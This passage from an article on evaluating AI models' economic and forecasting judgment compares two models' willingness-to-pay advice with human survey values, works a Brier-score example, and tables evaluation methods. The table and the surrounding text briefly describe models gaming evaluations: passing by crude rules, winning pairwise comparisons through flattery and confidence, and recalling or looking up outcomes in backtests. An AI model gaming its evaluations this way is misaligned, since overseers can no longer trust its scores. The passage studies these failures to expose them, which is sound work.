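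Passing these tests left plenty of room for disagreement. For an improvement of one level on the survey's six-level scale, the table gives the annual cost at which each of the newest models would be equally likely to recommend yes or no to a household on $75,000, along with the average value from the original survey of people:

| Area | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | People |
|---|---|---|---|
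| Local watershed | $1,155 | $1,623 | $316 |
| Distant watershed | $462 | $925 | $165 |
| Whole region | $1,463 | $2,066 | $300 |

If the policy for the local watershed cost $1,400 a year, Sonnet 5 would usually advise against it and Terra would usually advise in favour. Across all nine scenarios, Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times the human values, and Terra's about six times. The human values are an uncertain standard too. People's average value for the whole region was slightly lower than for the local watershed, though the difference was within the margin of error. The tests can't show which of the three sets of values is right.

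The way the question was asked also affected the answers. In an earlier round, the researchers asked for the most a household on $100,000 should pay, and Haiku's typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. Yet it had recommended that a household with less money pay $3,000. The researchers also always listed No before Yes, so some of the models' support for expensive policies may have come from that order.

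Alexander and Kling argue that the same approach would work outside economics. A forecast of how many nurses a country will need in 2040 should rise if the evaluator adds a million elderly people to the population, and should not change if the evaluator mentions having drunk coffee. As with the extra felony in the bail test, someone has to decide which changes should matter. A model could also pass by following a crude rule, such as recommending a fixed share of income, without weighing what the policy would achieve.

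### Three advisers

A small example shows how far the methods can disagree. Suppose three advisers answer ten yes-or-no questions, and the majority of an expert panel is right on seven. Adviser A gives a probability of 0.8 to the right answer on eight questions and to the wrong answer on the other two, both of which the panel majority got right. Adviser B always gives 0.9 to the majority's answer, and adviser C gives 0.5 to each answer on every question.

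A's Brier score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. B's is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25. To check consistency, the evaluator also asks each adviser for the probability that one of the claims is false. A gives 0.8 to the claim and 0.3 to its negation, while B's two answers and C's each add up to 1:

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Agreement with the panel | 50% | 100% | takes no side |
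| Guaranteed loss on the negation check | 0.0135 | 0 | 0 |

A is the most accurate but agrees with the panel on only five questions, because A was right on the three the panel missed and wrong on two the panel got right. A also fails the negation check, since the loss exceeds the 0.01 threshold. An evaluator who could not see the outcomes would probably choose B, who always agrees with the experts and never contradicts himself. B's extra confidence might also win over voters comparing the answers side by side.

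B scores no better than C, whose answers give the evaluator no information, but B's only problem is overconfidence. Reading each 90% as 70% would improve B's score to 0.21.

Ten questions are also far too few to be sure A is better. If one of the three questions the panel missed had turned out the other way, A would have scored 0.22 and B 0.17.

Using several methods helps most when one can expose what another rewards by mistake:

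| Method | What it needs | What it rewards by mistake | What can expose this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | A panel whose members first rate separately | Repeating the panel's mistakes | Later outcomes |
| Inference from many answers | Raters whose mistakes are mostly unrelated | Copying and shared mistakes | Questions with hidden answers |
| Pairwise preference | Many comparisons by people or models | Length, confidence and flattery | Pairs in which one answer is known to be wrong |
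| Later outcomes | Many questions that resolve soon and clearly | Luck, and copying a market price | Grading the reasoning; comparison with the price |
| Backtesting | Past events the model has not learned about | Remembering or finding the outcome | Forecasts of events that have not happened yet |
| Predicting another group's forecast | Two skilled groups that cannot communicate | Guessing the conventional view | Later outcomes |
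| Consistency checks | Logically related questions | Answering 50% to everything, or a coherent but false picture | Later outcomes |
| Grading of reasoning | A rubric and a judge who can apply it | Mentioning every listed point at length | Pairwise comparison without the rubric |
| Rating of arguments | Experts who can judge objections fairly | Sharing the raters' standards, or recognising who wrote the critique | A second panel from a rival school of thought |
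| Debate | Capable debaters and a judge who checks their claims | Persuasive false arguments | Solutions with known, marked errors |
| Tests of price, scope and income | Agreed predictions about what should change an answer | Following a crude rule | Asking for the same judgment in another format |
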